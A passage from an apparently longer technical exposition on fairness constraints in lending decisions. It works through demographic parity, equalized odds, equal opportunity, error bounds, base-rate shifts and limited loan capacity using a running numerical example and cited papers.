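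In both cases the frontier is a straight line, because every changed decision is certain to be a mistake. Menon and Williamson then replace the certain outcomes with probabilities that rise smoothly with a person's position and equal 0.5 at position 0. The frontier becomes curved, because the outcome for people near 0 is almost a coin toss and a decision-maker loses little by changing its decision about them.

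### A frontier between the groups' errors

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of frontier, which plots one group's error against the other's and omits the decision-maker's total utility. A group's error is its members' average loss from wrong decisions. A rule is on this frontier if no other rule reduces one of the two errors, or the difference between them, without increasing another of these three quantities. The frontier can therefore include rules that serve very different priorities, such as minimizing total error, the error of the worse-off group, or the difference between the two errors.

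Liang and colleagues' frontier can include rules that make decisions worse for both groups, provided that the difference between the groups shrinks. They cite evidence that some people have such preferences: in an experiment on dividing money, 31% of subjects were willing to choose a more equal division that left everyone with less.

Whether such rules are on the frontier depends on the information available. Suppose a designer finds the rule that minimizes group A's error and the rule that minimizes group B's. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules. Balance can arise when the same fact means different things in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might signal good job opportunities among high earners and evictions among low earners.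 Skew is likely when the data are more informative about one group, as when hospitals keep better records on wealthier patients.

Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best rule to the other's, so any move along it that helps one group harms the other. With skewed inputs, the frontier usually extends to rules that increase both groups' errors. In one of their examples, a test is right for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other, and the designer cannot see which group a person belongs to. Following the test is best for both groups. The designer can equalize their errors only by deciding no better than a coin toss, which raises both error rates to one half.

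The lending example is also skewed, but in favour of B, even though B has the lower selection rate. If each default counts as a loss of 1.5 and each refusal of someone who would have repaid counts as a loss of 1, the lender's best rule has an average loss of 0.34 in A and 0.31 in B.

If the designer can see group membership, the group with the higher error keeps its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier. The lender can therefore equalize the errors only by making worse decisions about B, for instance by refusing six of B's best applicants, which lowers the lender's utility by 3. If the lender sees only the scores, its best way to equalize the errors is to approve a tenth of the people who score 0.2 in both groups. This raises both errors to 0.36 and lowers its utility by 7.

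The theorem uses the same loss to measure accuracy and fairness, so it does not describe the trade-off between a lender's earnings and demographic parity.

Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who can ban or blur the data a company uses, while the company chooses the most accurate rule. Banning group membership as an input then leaves every regulator worse off, whatever their priorities, if and only if the remaining inputs are group-balanced. Banning any other input that affects the company's decisions also leaves every regulator worse off if the company may use group membership, but if it may not, a regulator can sometimes do best by banning another useful input. Liang and colleagues apply this to American colleges, which may no longer use race in admissions. Under that restriction, excluding test scores could be the best policy for some regulators.

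## How much loss does the base-rate gap force, however good the predictions?

The losses calculated so far depend on the lender's scores, so better data would change them. Suppose the lender knew exactly who would repay. Without a constraint, it would lend to the 59 repayers in group A and the 41 in group B and earn 100 instead of 35. Equalized odds would leave these earnings unchanged, but demographic parity would reduce them by 18, a loss that no improvement in the lender's predictions could remove.

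### Demographic parity with perfect prediction

A lender with perfect foresight can equalize the selection rates by refusing 18 repayers in A, losing 1 on each, or by lending to 18 people in B who will default, losing 1.5 on each. The first option loses 18 and the second 27, with any mixture in between, so the fairness loss is 18.

If w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, the loss per applicant is

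(p_A − p_B) × min[w_A(u₁₁ − u₀₁), w_B(u₀₀ − u₁₀)].

When the groups are the same size, the lender refuses repayers in A if its break-even score is above 0.5 and lends to defaulters in B if that score is below 0.5. Unequal group sizes can reverse this choice. If A had 180 of the 200 applicants and B had 20, the lender would lose 32.4 by refusing repayers in A but 5.4 by lending to 3.6 defaulters in B, so it would lend to the defaulters.

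Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, show that, for any number of groups with perfectly predictable outcomes, the lowest error rate under demographic parity is the average distance between the groups' base rates and a common selection rate, weighted by group size. The weighted median of the base rates minimizes this distance. Suppose a third group of 100 applicants had a base rate of 0.30. The median would be 0.41, so the lender would refuse 18 repayers in A and accept 11 defaulters in the new group. For this lender, that choice also minimizes the financial loss, at 34.5.

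With the original two groups, 82 is the most that any algorithm can earn under demographic parity, because a lender with perfect foresight could follow any rule that a less informed lender might use. The fairness loss, however, can be smaller than the 18 lost with perfect foresight. With its actual scores, the lender loses only 7.5, because it cannot identify all the good loans that parity would make it give up. Perfect prediction would raise its earnings under parity from 27.5 to 82 and more than double the fairness loss. A regulator who looked only at the fairness loss would conclude that parity was costing the lender more, even though the lender was earning about three times as much under it.

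### A bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound on error rates that holds for every algorithm. Under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap. The proof is short:

1. Wrong approvals push a group's selection rate above its base rate, and wrong refusals push it below. The difference between the two rates is therefore the number of wrong approvals minus the number of wrong refusals, divided by the size of the group.
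2. The error rate adds these two kinds of mistake instead of subtracting one from the other. It is therefore at least as large as the distance between the selection rate and the base rate.
3. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate r. The two error rates then add up to at least |p_A − r| + |r − p_B|.
4. Going from p_A to p_B by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly, so the sum is at least p_A − p_B.

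At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the gap or more. In the lending example, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.18, so one of them is at least 0.09. A lender with perfect foresight achieves the minimum sum of 0.18 by choosing any common selection rate between 0.41 and 0.59 and making only the errors needed to reach that rate.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If B were a tenth of all applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could make no mistakes in A and be wrong about 18% of applicants in B. Only 1.8% of all its decisions would be wrong, so an auditor who checked overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors.

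Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in methods that remove information about group membership from the data before a model is trained. If the altered data look the same for both groups, every rule based on them satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies to all such rules. If some difference in selection rates remains, the errors must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus that difference. For a perfect predictor, the difference in selection rates equals the base-rate gap, so the bound is zero.

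### How loose the bound can be

The lender's best rule under demographic parity approves 50 people in each group. In A, 10 of the 50 approved default, and the lender refuses 19 people who would have repaid. In B, 19 of the 50 default, and the lender refuses 10 who would have repaid. The error rate is 0.29 in each group, so the two rates sum to 0.58, more than three times the bound of 0.18.

The bound counts only the surplus of one kind of mistake over the other, which is nine people in each group. Each group also has ten defaulters who got loans and ten repayers who did not. These 20 mistakes cancel out in the selection rate and account for the remaining 0.40. The lender makes them because its scores are imperfect.

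A bound on total error also doesn't bound the error that parity adds. The lender's best unconstrained rule has an error rate of 0.29 in each group too, so demographic parity reduces its earnings by 7.5 without reducing its accuracy.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows a similar pattern. They trained neural networks on 1994 US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. They also trained some of the networks so that their internal features made it hard for a second network to infer a person's sex.

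| Training | Selection gap | Lower bound on the sum of errors | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| Strong penalty | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| Very strong penalty | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

With the strong penalty, the bound rose by 0.157, but the actual errors rose by only 0.020. The very strong penalty added another 0.065 to the errors and hardly changed the selection gap. The base rates cannot explain that last increase, since the network with the strong penalty was already almost as close to parity.

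For imperfect predictions, the exact minimum loss depends on all the scores. Xian and colleagues show that a rule's expected error is the average distance between people's scores and the decisions about them, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Demographic parity can therefore increase error even when base rates are equal. In one of their examples, a third of each group has the outcome. The scores identify these people perfectly in one group, but everyone in the other group has a score of one third. The most accurate rule approves a third of the first group and nobody in the second, and the two groups' error rates add up to 0.33. Under demographic parity, the lowest possible sum is 0.44.

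### Why equalized odds is different

Perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds even when base rates differ. The table compares the most the lender can earn using its actual scores with the most it can earn using perfect predictions.

| Constraint | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 27.5 | 82 |
| Equal opportunity | 29.1 | 100 |
| Equalized odds | 27.9 | 100 |

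Better prediction can remove the whole loss from equalized odds, but only if it covers both groups. Suppose the lender learned exactly who would repay in A and nothing new about B. Its unconstrained earnings would rise to 69, but under equalized odds it would earn 28.9, so the fairness loss would rise from 7.1 to 40. Because its decisions in A could be no better than those in B, it would have to refuse 36 people in A who it knew would repay and lend to about three who it knew would default.

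For this reason, we cannot determine from the base rates alone how much loss equalized odds forces. In *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, Zhong and Tandon (2024) derive an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier that violates equalized odds by no more than a given amount. The limit also depends on the statistics of the data. Zhong and Tandon compare it with the results of existing methods on data about reoffending, income and law students.

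### Equalized odds limits the selection gap

Equalized odds does not make selection rates equal, but it does fix the difference between them. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved that the selection gap can be no larger than the base-rate gap. The exact value comes from the equation that Matsui Smola and Smola use to show that equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity:

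selection gap = base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|.

The lender's best rule under equalized odds has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.607 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.218. Multiplying the difference, 0.389, by the base-rate gap of 0.18 gives a selection gap of 0.07, or 44.8 loans per 100 applicants in A against 37.8 in B. As prediction improves, TPR − FPR approaches 1 and the selection gap approaches 0.18.

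At the other extreme, when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity (equal selection rates) only if its TPR equals its FPR. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer inspection. A third of its older applicants repay on time, but only a tenth of its younger ones do. The bank can satisfy both constraints by preselecting 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. Of the 2,400 applicants it preselects, 660 (27.5%) repay, the same share as among all 8,000 applicants and no better than the bank would expect from choosing at random. They recommend comparing base rates before imposing demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use because it does not require data on outcomes.

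Matsui Smola and Smola also derive a lower bound on error between these extremes. If p is the base rate of the whole population, every rule that satisfies equalized odds has an error rate of at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap).

Half of all applicants in the lending example repay. If a regulator required equalized odds and capped the selection gap at 9 percentage points (half the base-rate gap), at least a quarter of the lender's decisions would be wrong, even if it predicted repayment perfectly. Its best option would be to refuse a random half of the repayers in each group, at a cost of 50. Without equalized odds, it could meet the same limit by refusing nine repayers in group A, at a cost of 9.

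When exactly half the population repays, any rule that satisfies equalized odds and approves repayers at least as often as defaulters attains the bound. The lender's best rule with its actual scores does so, with an error rate of 0.306. If repayers were a minority, a rule would attain the bound only by approving no defaulters, because refusing a given share of repayers would cause fewer mistakes than approving the same share of defaulters. If repayers were a majority, a rule would have to approve all of them to attain it.

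### Predictive signal and total unfairness

Most rules satisfy neither demographic parity nor equalized odds exactly. Matsui Smola and Smola cover these too, with a bound on TPR − FPR, which they call the predictive signal. It is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for one that chooses at random. For any lending rule,

SR(A) − SR(B) = p_A[TPR(A) − TPR(B)] + (1 − p_A)[FPR(A) − FPR(B)] + (p_A − p_B)[TPR(B) − FPR(B)],

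where SR is the selection rate. The first two terms on the right are a weighted average of the gaps in TPR and FPR, so together they cannot exceed the larger of the two gaps. Rearranging gives a limit on the signal in B, and the same argument with the groups exchanged gives it for A:

signal ≤ (selection gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap.

The sum in brackets is the rule's total unfairness. To have a signal of 0.4, the lender must accept total unfairness of at least 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072, but it can choose which criterion to violate.

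| Rule | Selection gap | Larger error-rate gap | Limit on signal | Signal in A | Signal in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.300 | 0.288 | none (3.27) | 0.434 | 0.322 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.488 | 0.434 | 0.410 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Equalized odds | 0.070 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

The limit has no effect on the unconstrained rule, because no signal can exceed 1. That rule is far more unfair than its signal requires.

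Every rule that satisfies equalized odds attains the bound. The lender's strongest possible signal under equalized odds is 0.42. It can get any weaker signal by applying its usual rule to a random share of applications and refusing the rest. This lowers the selection gap and keeps the error rates equal, but it also lowers earnings, so the lender has no reason to do it unless someone limits the gap. To get a signal above 0.42, the lender has to give up equalized odds, and whether it can still attain the bound depends on the data. Its best rule under demographic parity attains the bound here because the gaps in TPR and FPR are the same size and favour the same group.

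Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the strongest signal compatible with equalized odds in two sets of income data and in the COMPAS data. In each case, it equalled the strongest signal that any cutoff could achieve in the group that was harder to predict, so by this measure equalized odds did not reduce that group's signal. In the census data on men and women, the strongest compatible signal was 0.633, compared with 0.730 for a cutoff designed for the easier group. Methods that try to remove group information from the data did worse, and most had much less signal than their remaining unfairness allowed.

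### When equal opportunity makes predictions useless

Equal opportunity also causes no loss when predictions are perfect, but when they are imperfect it can remove the entire benefit of using scores. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that in some populations, no rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant rule, which approves everyone or refuses everyone.

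One of their examples corresponds to 80 loan applicants in two groups. The first group has 30 people with a score of 0.45 and 10 with a score of 0.75. The second has 20 people with a score of 0.75 and 20 with a score of 0.8. The most accurate rule refuses the 30 people with a score of 0.45 and makes 25 mistakes on average, whereas approving everyone leads to 28.

Under equal opportunity, the lender can't improve on approving everyone, because each step towards the unconstrained rule adds more mistakes than it avoids. Refusing one person with a score of 0.45 in the first group avoids 0.1 mistakes on average, but it lowers that group's TPR. To lower the second group's TPR by the same amount, the lender has to refuse 0.89 people with a score of 0.75, which adds 0.44 mistakes.

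Equal opportunity eliminates everything the lender gained from its scores, but that gain was only three fewer mistakes in 80 decisions.

Pinzón and colleagues also show that this case cannot arise if each group includes some people above the break-even score and some below it. If refusing everyone is the best constant rule, the lender can improve on it by approving a few high-scoring people in both groups, in proportions that keep the TPRs equal. If approving everyone is best, the lender can refuse a few low-scoring people in the same way. Their proof is for accuracy, but the argument works for any break-even score. Both groups in the running example meet the condition, but the second group in the example with 80 applicants does not, because it has nobody below 0.5.

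The extreme case can occur without a base-rate gap. Suppose the ten best applicants in the first group were certain to repay and everyone in the second group had a score of 0.5875, so that both base rates were 0.5875. Refusing one person with a score of 0.45 would still avoid 0.1 mistakes, but making the matching change in the second group would add 0.13 mistakes. Approving everyone would therefore remain the best rule under equal opportunity.

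*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies such limits more generally, using the ratio between two groups' average losses from decisions. If nobody can predict one group's outcomes well, equalizing the losses means raising the other group's loss to at least the same level, whatever the base rates. A lender with perfect foresight in A and its present scores in B could have error rates of 0 in A and 0.29 in B, averaging 0.145. To equalize them, it would have to make at least 29 avoidable mistakes in A, doubling the average.

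## How does the frontier move when base rates change?

In the lending example, group B has a lower base rate than group A because more of its members have low scores, while a given score means the same in both groups. A base rate can also change without any change in how informative the evidence is. Suppose a recession lowered A's base rate from 0.59 to 0.41, but the mix of application files among repayers stayed the same, as did the mix among defaulters. A file that used to get a score of 0.8 would now get a lower one, because a smaller share of the people with such files would repay.

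Bayes' rule gives the new scores. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) apply it to each group separately, multiplying the odds of repayment, s/(1 − s), by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For group A, this ratio is 0.695/1.439, or 0.483.

| | Best files | Middling files | Worst files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before the recession | 50 people at 0.8 | 30 at 0.5 | 20 at 0.2 |
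| A after the recession | 42 people at 0.66 | 32 at 0.33 | 26 at 0.11 |
| B | 20 people at 0.8 | 30 at 0.5 | 50 at 0.2 |

After the recession, A has the same base rate as B, but the lender would earn 6.2 from A and 10 from B. The recession caused what statisticians call label shift, or prior probability shift. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of applicants that leaves the chance of repayment for any given file unchanged.

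### Equalized odds and the value of knowing the group

If repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and defaulters do too, the groups have the same ROC curve whatever their base rates, and the loss from equalized odds has a simple form.

1. In a group with base rate b, a rule with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR earns b × TPR − 1.5(1 − b) × FPR per person. For a fixed rule, this is a straight line in b.
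2. Let V(b) be the most the lender can earn per person at base rate b. It is the highest of all these lines, so it is convex: it bends upwards or stays straight, but never bends downwards.
3. Equalized odds forces the same TPR and FPR on both groups. The average over the groups is then the expression in step 1 with b replaced by the pooled base rate, the share of all applicants who repay. The best the lender can do is V(pooled base rate).
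4. Without the constraint, the lender earns the average of V(b_A) and V(b_B), weighted by group size.

So

fairness loss = w_A V(b_A) + w_B V(b_B) − V(w_A b_A + w_B b_B),

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of applicants. Because V is convex, this is never negative. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) proves the corresponding fact about accuracy, that the lowest achievable error rate is a concave function of the base rate.

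A lender who saw the files but not the groups would also have to act on the pooled base rate, and would also earn V at that rate. The loss therefore equals the value to the lender of knowing the group. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, defines the value of information as the expected improvement in a decision from learning it first. This value cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information.

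Acting on a pooled rate can hold individuals in different groups to different risk cutoffs. For example, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that using a model without race to screen everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5% in effect sets the cutoff at an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

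The formula does not apply to the running example, where the groups have different ROC curves. In that example, an unconstrained lender gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, but imposing equalized odds still lowers the lender's utility by 7.1.

### Three pairs of base rates

Suppose the lender knows only an applicant's group and whether they passed a credit check. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters pass. The groups are equal in size. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.5.

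The lender can refuse everyone, which earns 0. It can lend only to those who pass the check, which earns 0.8b − 1.5 × 0.2(1 − b) = 1.1b − 0.3. Or it can lend to everyone, which earns b − 1.5(1 − b) = 2.5b − 1.5. V(b) is the largest of the three. Using the check is best for base rates between 0.27 and 0.86. Below that range the lender should refuse everyone, and above it the lender should lend even to people who fail.

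| Base rates | Unconstrained | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.096 |

The figures are earnings per applicant. In the first two rows, the lender earns the most by using the check in both groups. It earns 0.36 and 0.14 in the first row and 0.47 and 0.03 in the second, and both pairs average 0.25. Since it treats passes and failures the same way in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds without being required to. In the third row, the check would earn 0.58 in the stronger group but lose 0.08 in the weaker one, so the unconstrained lender refuses everyone in the weaker group and averages 0.29. Equalized odds rules that out. The pooled base rate is 0.5 in every row, and V(0.5) = 0.25.

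Demographic parity reduces the lender's profit more in each row. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, 56% of the first group pass and 44% of the second. The lender lends to 44% of each group, so out of every 100 people in the stronger group, it refuses 12 who passed and gives up the 0.64 it would have earned on each. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, it refuses 24 such people and gives up 0.76 on each. In the last row, it refuses 36 and gives up 0.85 on each, and it also lends to the 32% of the weaker group who pass, losing 0.25 on each.

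Bargh and colleagues give a geometric reason for this. On a graph of TPR against FPR, all the rules that select a share q of a group lie on a straight line through the point (q, q), and the line's slope depends on the group's base rate. If two groups have different base rates, their lines meet only at (q, q), where the lender is choosing at random. The angle between the lines widens as the base rates move further apart. Under parity with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the group with the higher base rate has a TPR of 0.49 and an FPR of 0.12, while the other group has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2.

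As the gap between base rates widens further, the lender's earnings rise without a constraint, stay the same under equalized odds, and fall under demographic parity. At base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the unconstrained lender earns 0.375, because group membership now strongly predicts repayment. It still earns 0.25 under equalized odds, but only 0.026 under demographic parity.

The zeros in the first two rows depend on the check having only two results, which makes V straight over long stretches. If scores are instead continuous and the TPR is the square root of the FPR at every cutoff, then V(b) = b²/[6(1 − b)] for base rates up to 0.75. V is curved throughout this range, so any gap within it causes some loss. When the average base rate is 0.5, the loss per applicant is 0.003 for a gap of 0.1, 0.014 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.063 for a gap of 0.4. For small gaps on any smooth curve, the loss is about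 half the curvature of V, multiplied by w_A w_B and the square of the gap.

The curvature of V depends on the evidence. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows how to compute the ROC curve from the lowest error at every base rate, and how to compute those errors from the ROC curve. A lender forecasting its loss at new base rates would therefore need the whole ROC curve, not just the true and false positive rates at its current cutoff.

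### Base rates alone do not determine the loss

Wilms and Heitz describe the base rate as one important characteristic of a group's score distribution. The frontier also depends on the rest of the distribution, and two small examples show how much. Both use groups of 100 and the usual break-even score of 0.6.

Fairness constraints can greatly reduce a lender's earnings even when two groups have the same base rate. Suppose half the people in the first group have a score of 0.8 and half have 0.2, while everyone in the second has 0.5, so both base rates are 0.5. The unconstrained lender makes 50 loans in the first group and none in the second, and earns 25. Demographic parity requires 50 unprofitable loans in the second group, which halves its earnings. Equal opportunity requires 80 loans there, which reduces them to 5. Under equalized odds the lender earns nothing, because it cannot tell repayers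 from defaulters in the second group, and the constraint therefore forbids it from distinguishing them in the first.

Now suppose half the first group have a score of 0.8 and half 0.5, while half the second group have 0.8 and half 0.2. The base rates are 0.65 and 0.5. The lender earns 50 by approving everyone who scores 0.8. That is half of each group, so demographic parity doesn't reduce its earnings even though the base rates differ. Equal opportunity does, because the TPR is 0.62 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The lender loses least by refusing about 12 applicants who score 0.8 in the second group, which has the lower base rate. This reduces its earnings by 5.8.

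*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) shows a related effect of evidence quality by constructing two sources of information that are worth the same to an unconstrained decision-maker, though one has noise targeted at a single group. With that source, equalized odds permits only rules that ignore the data. Similarly, when the base rate is 0.5 in both groups, the credit check earns 0.25 per applicant, as does a check that is perfect in one group and random in the other. Equalized odds leaves the first check's earnings unchanged but reduces the second's to zero.

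Cases with no loss of utility are rare when scores are continuous. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that for almost every set of group score distributions with densities, the best unconstrained rule violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that if the distributions were drawn at random in any reasonable way, the probability of an exception would be zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of the violation or the utility lost by removing it.

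### Infra-marginality

In the second example, the lender applies the same cutoff to everybody, yet its TPR differs by 18 percentage points between the groups. The difference comes entirely from refused people, who have a score of 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on whom it would just barely approve, at the margin. Selection rates, error rates and predictive values are averages that include people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups held to the same standard and match between groups held to different standards.

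A change in who applies can by itself change a group's selection rate, TPR and FPR. If 50 more people from group B applied in the running example, each with a score of 0.2, B's base rate would fall from 0.41 to 0.34. Under the unconstrained rule, its selection rate would drop from 0.20 to 0.13, its TPR from 0.39 to 0.31 and its FPR from 0.07 to 0.04, even though the lender's decisions about the original applicants would stay the same.

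The problem first drew attention in tests for human discrimination. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces one popular method, the outcome test, to the economist Gary Becker. The test compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than other borrowers, the lender has presumably held them to a higher standard.

When a default cost 0.9 in the running example, the lender used one cutoff for both groups, and its borrowers repaid at a rate of 0.6875 in A and 0.62 in B. An outcome test would wrongly indicate that A faced the stricter standard. The rule that equalizes positive predictive values would pass the test, even though it refuses 18 people in B with a score that is good enough in A. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) proposes estimating the cutoffs and the risk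 distributions together. It applies this method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and shows that the outcome test can also mislead in practice.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use diabetes screening to argue against equalizing such averages. In a survey of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. Screening everyone above a 1.5% risk would include 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, so a two-point gap in base rates goes with a twelve-point gap in selection rates. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would have one they don't need. The argument is strongest when, as here, the benefits and harms of a decision fall on the person it is about.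 It is weaker for lending, because a lender's break-even score reflects the lender's interests, which may differ from the applicant's.

### The break-even score and the size of the groups

The next table returns to the credit check, with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and varies only the cost of a default.

| Cost of a default | Break-even score | Unconstrained | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
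|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.415 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the extremes, the lender wants to approve everyone or no one, and no constraint reduces its profit. In between, the loss rises and falls unevenly. In the pooled population, people who pass have a score of 0.8 and people who fail have a score of 0.2. Equalized odds reduces profit when the break-even score is close to either score, because the lender then wants to treat the same result differently in the two groups. At a default cost of 4, for instance, people who pass have a score of 0.90 in the stronger group, which is well worth a loan, and 0.63 in the weaker one, which is too low. A lender that has to treat all passes alike makes no profit on them.

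Group sizes matter because the pooled base rate lies closer to that of the larger group. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a default cost of 1.5, as before, the pooled rate would be 0.74 if the weaker group made up 10% of applicants. The lender would use the check for everyone and earn 0.008 less per applicant than under the unconstrained rule. If the weaker group made up 90%, the pooled rate would be 0.26, slightly too low for the check to be profitable. The lender would refuse everyone, including the good applicants in the smaller group, and earn nothing, compared with 0.058 per applicant under the unconstrained rule.

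### Limited places

So far the lender could make every loan it wanted. Suppose instead that it has capital for only a fixed number of loans. In the running example, demographic parity then reduces the lender's utility as follows.

| Most loans possible | Unconstrained earnings | Earnings under parity | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 35 | 23.75 | 11.25 |
| 100 or more | 35 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

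With 40 loans, the lender can give 20 to each group and still lend only to people with a score of 0.8. With 70, parity requires 35 in each group, but B has only 20 people at 0.8. The lender has to give the other 15 loans in B to people with a score of 0.5, and each one displaces somebody in A with a score of 0.8. The lender loses 0.75 on each of these 15 loans, three times as much as when capital is plentiful and lending to B displaces nobody in A.

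Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, analyse such cases by counting swaps, in which one person loses a place and another gains it. There cannot be more swaps than places or than people refused, and with two groups, parity never needs more swaps than the smaller group has members. Each swap loses at most one success, so the loss must be small when places are very scarce, when nearly everyone gets one, or when one group is tiny. They conclude that the loss is typically largest near the selection rate an unconstrained decision-maker would choose, and that studies which look only at that rate overstate the loss at other resource levels. They also suggest adding places for the disadvantaged group, which may be politically easier than taking them from others. In the example, increasing the number of loans from 70 to 100 lets the lender reach parity without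 refusing anyone in A whom it would otherwise approve.

Their experiments on American income data changed one feature at a time. Shrinking the base-rate gap reduced the loss of precision (PPV), more so under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Making the disadvantaged group smaller also reduced the loss, as did adding noise to everyone's data. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, most of all under equal opportunity.

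When resources are scarce, that last effect can be extreme even if base rates are equal. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that the price of equal opportunity has no upper bound when a decision-maker knows much more about one group than about another. For example, a programme for gifted children might have 100 places for two districts, each with 10,000 children, of whom 1% are gifted. The first district has identified its 100 gifted children with certainty. In the second, nobody can tell which children are gifted, so every child has a score of 0.01.

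If all 100 places go to the first district, the programme admits 100 gifted children. Under demographic parity, each district gets 50 places and the programme admits 50.5 gifted children on average. Equal opportunity requires admitting the same share of gifted children from each district, so 99 places must go to the second district by lottery, and the programme admits only about two gifted children in total. Equal opportunity is therefore far stricter than parity here, although Hardt and colleagues presented it as the less demanding of the two constraints.

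Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two alternatives for which the loss of utility is bounded. One, known as proportional fairness, maximizes the product of the groups' success rates. The other keeps equal opportunity but compares each group's successes with the number it could have had if it received every place. With every place, the first district could have had 100 successes and the second only one. Both proposals give each district 50 places.

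### When base rates shift after deployment

A lender usually sets its cutoffs using old data and keeps them. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) found that in records of American defendants, base rates changed by different amounts for Caucasians and African-Americans between 2013 and 2014.

Whether a fair rule stays fair depends on the kind of shift. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if only base rates change, equalized odds and equal opportunity still hold, because TPR and FPR stay the same. Selection rates and predictive values change, so demographic parity and PPV parity generally fail.

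Suppose the lender with the credit check reached parity when the base rates were 0.7 and 0.3, by approving 61% of those who passed in the stronger group and everyone who passed in the weaker one. The base rates then move to 0.6 and 0.4. The old rule now approves 34% of the stronger group and 44% of the weaker, so a rule designed to remove a disparity in favor of the stronger group creates one in favor of the weaker group. The lender also earns 0.180 per applicant under the old rule, compared with 0.211 under an updated rule with exact parity.

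Equal changes in the two base rates also break parity, because the selection rate changes by TPR − FPR for each unit of change in the base rate, which is 0.37 in the stronger group and 0.6 in the weaker. If both base rates rose by 10 points, the selection rate would rise by 3.7 points in the stronger group and 6 in the weaker. Asiaee and Aryan show that an informative rule can satisfy parity both before and after a shift only if the two base-rate changes happen to be in exact inverse proportion to the groups' values of TPR − FPR.

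*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) uses the same slopes to limit how much a violation of demographic parity can grow. With two groups, the increase is at most the size of each group's base-rate change times its TPR − FPR, summed over both groups, so the limit is looser for more accurate rules. In the example, the limit is 0.1 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 9.7 points, and the violation grows by exactly that much because the base rates move in opposite directions.

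*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) finds that equal opportunity and PPV parity are more sensitive to the proportion of positive outcomes than equal accuracy is. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but the paper studies how the possible values of each measure are distributed at different proportions, rather than following one rule as the proportion changes. When a group has few repayers, its TPR is estimated from few people, so an audit may find a large gap by chance even if the underlying rates are equal.

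A policy that remains fair when base rates change can become unprofitable. If the base rates in the credit-check example fell to 0.3 and 0.2, lending to everyone who passes would still satisfy equalized odds, but the lender would lose 0.025 per applicant.

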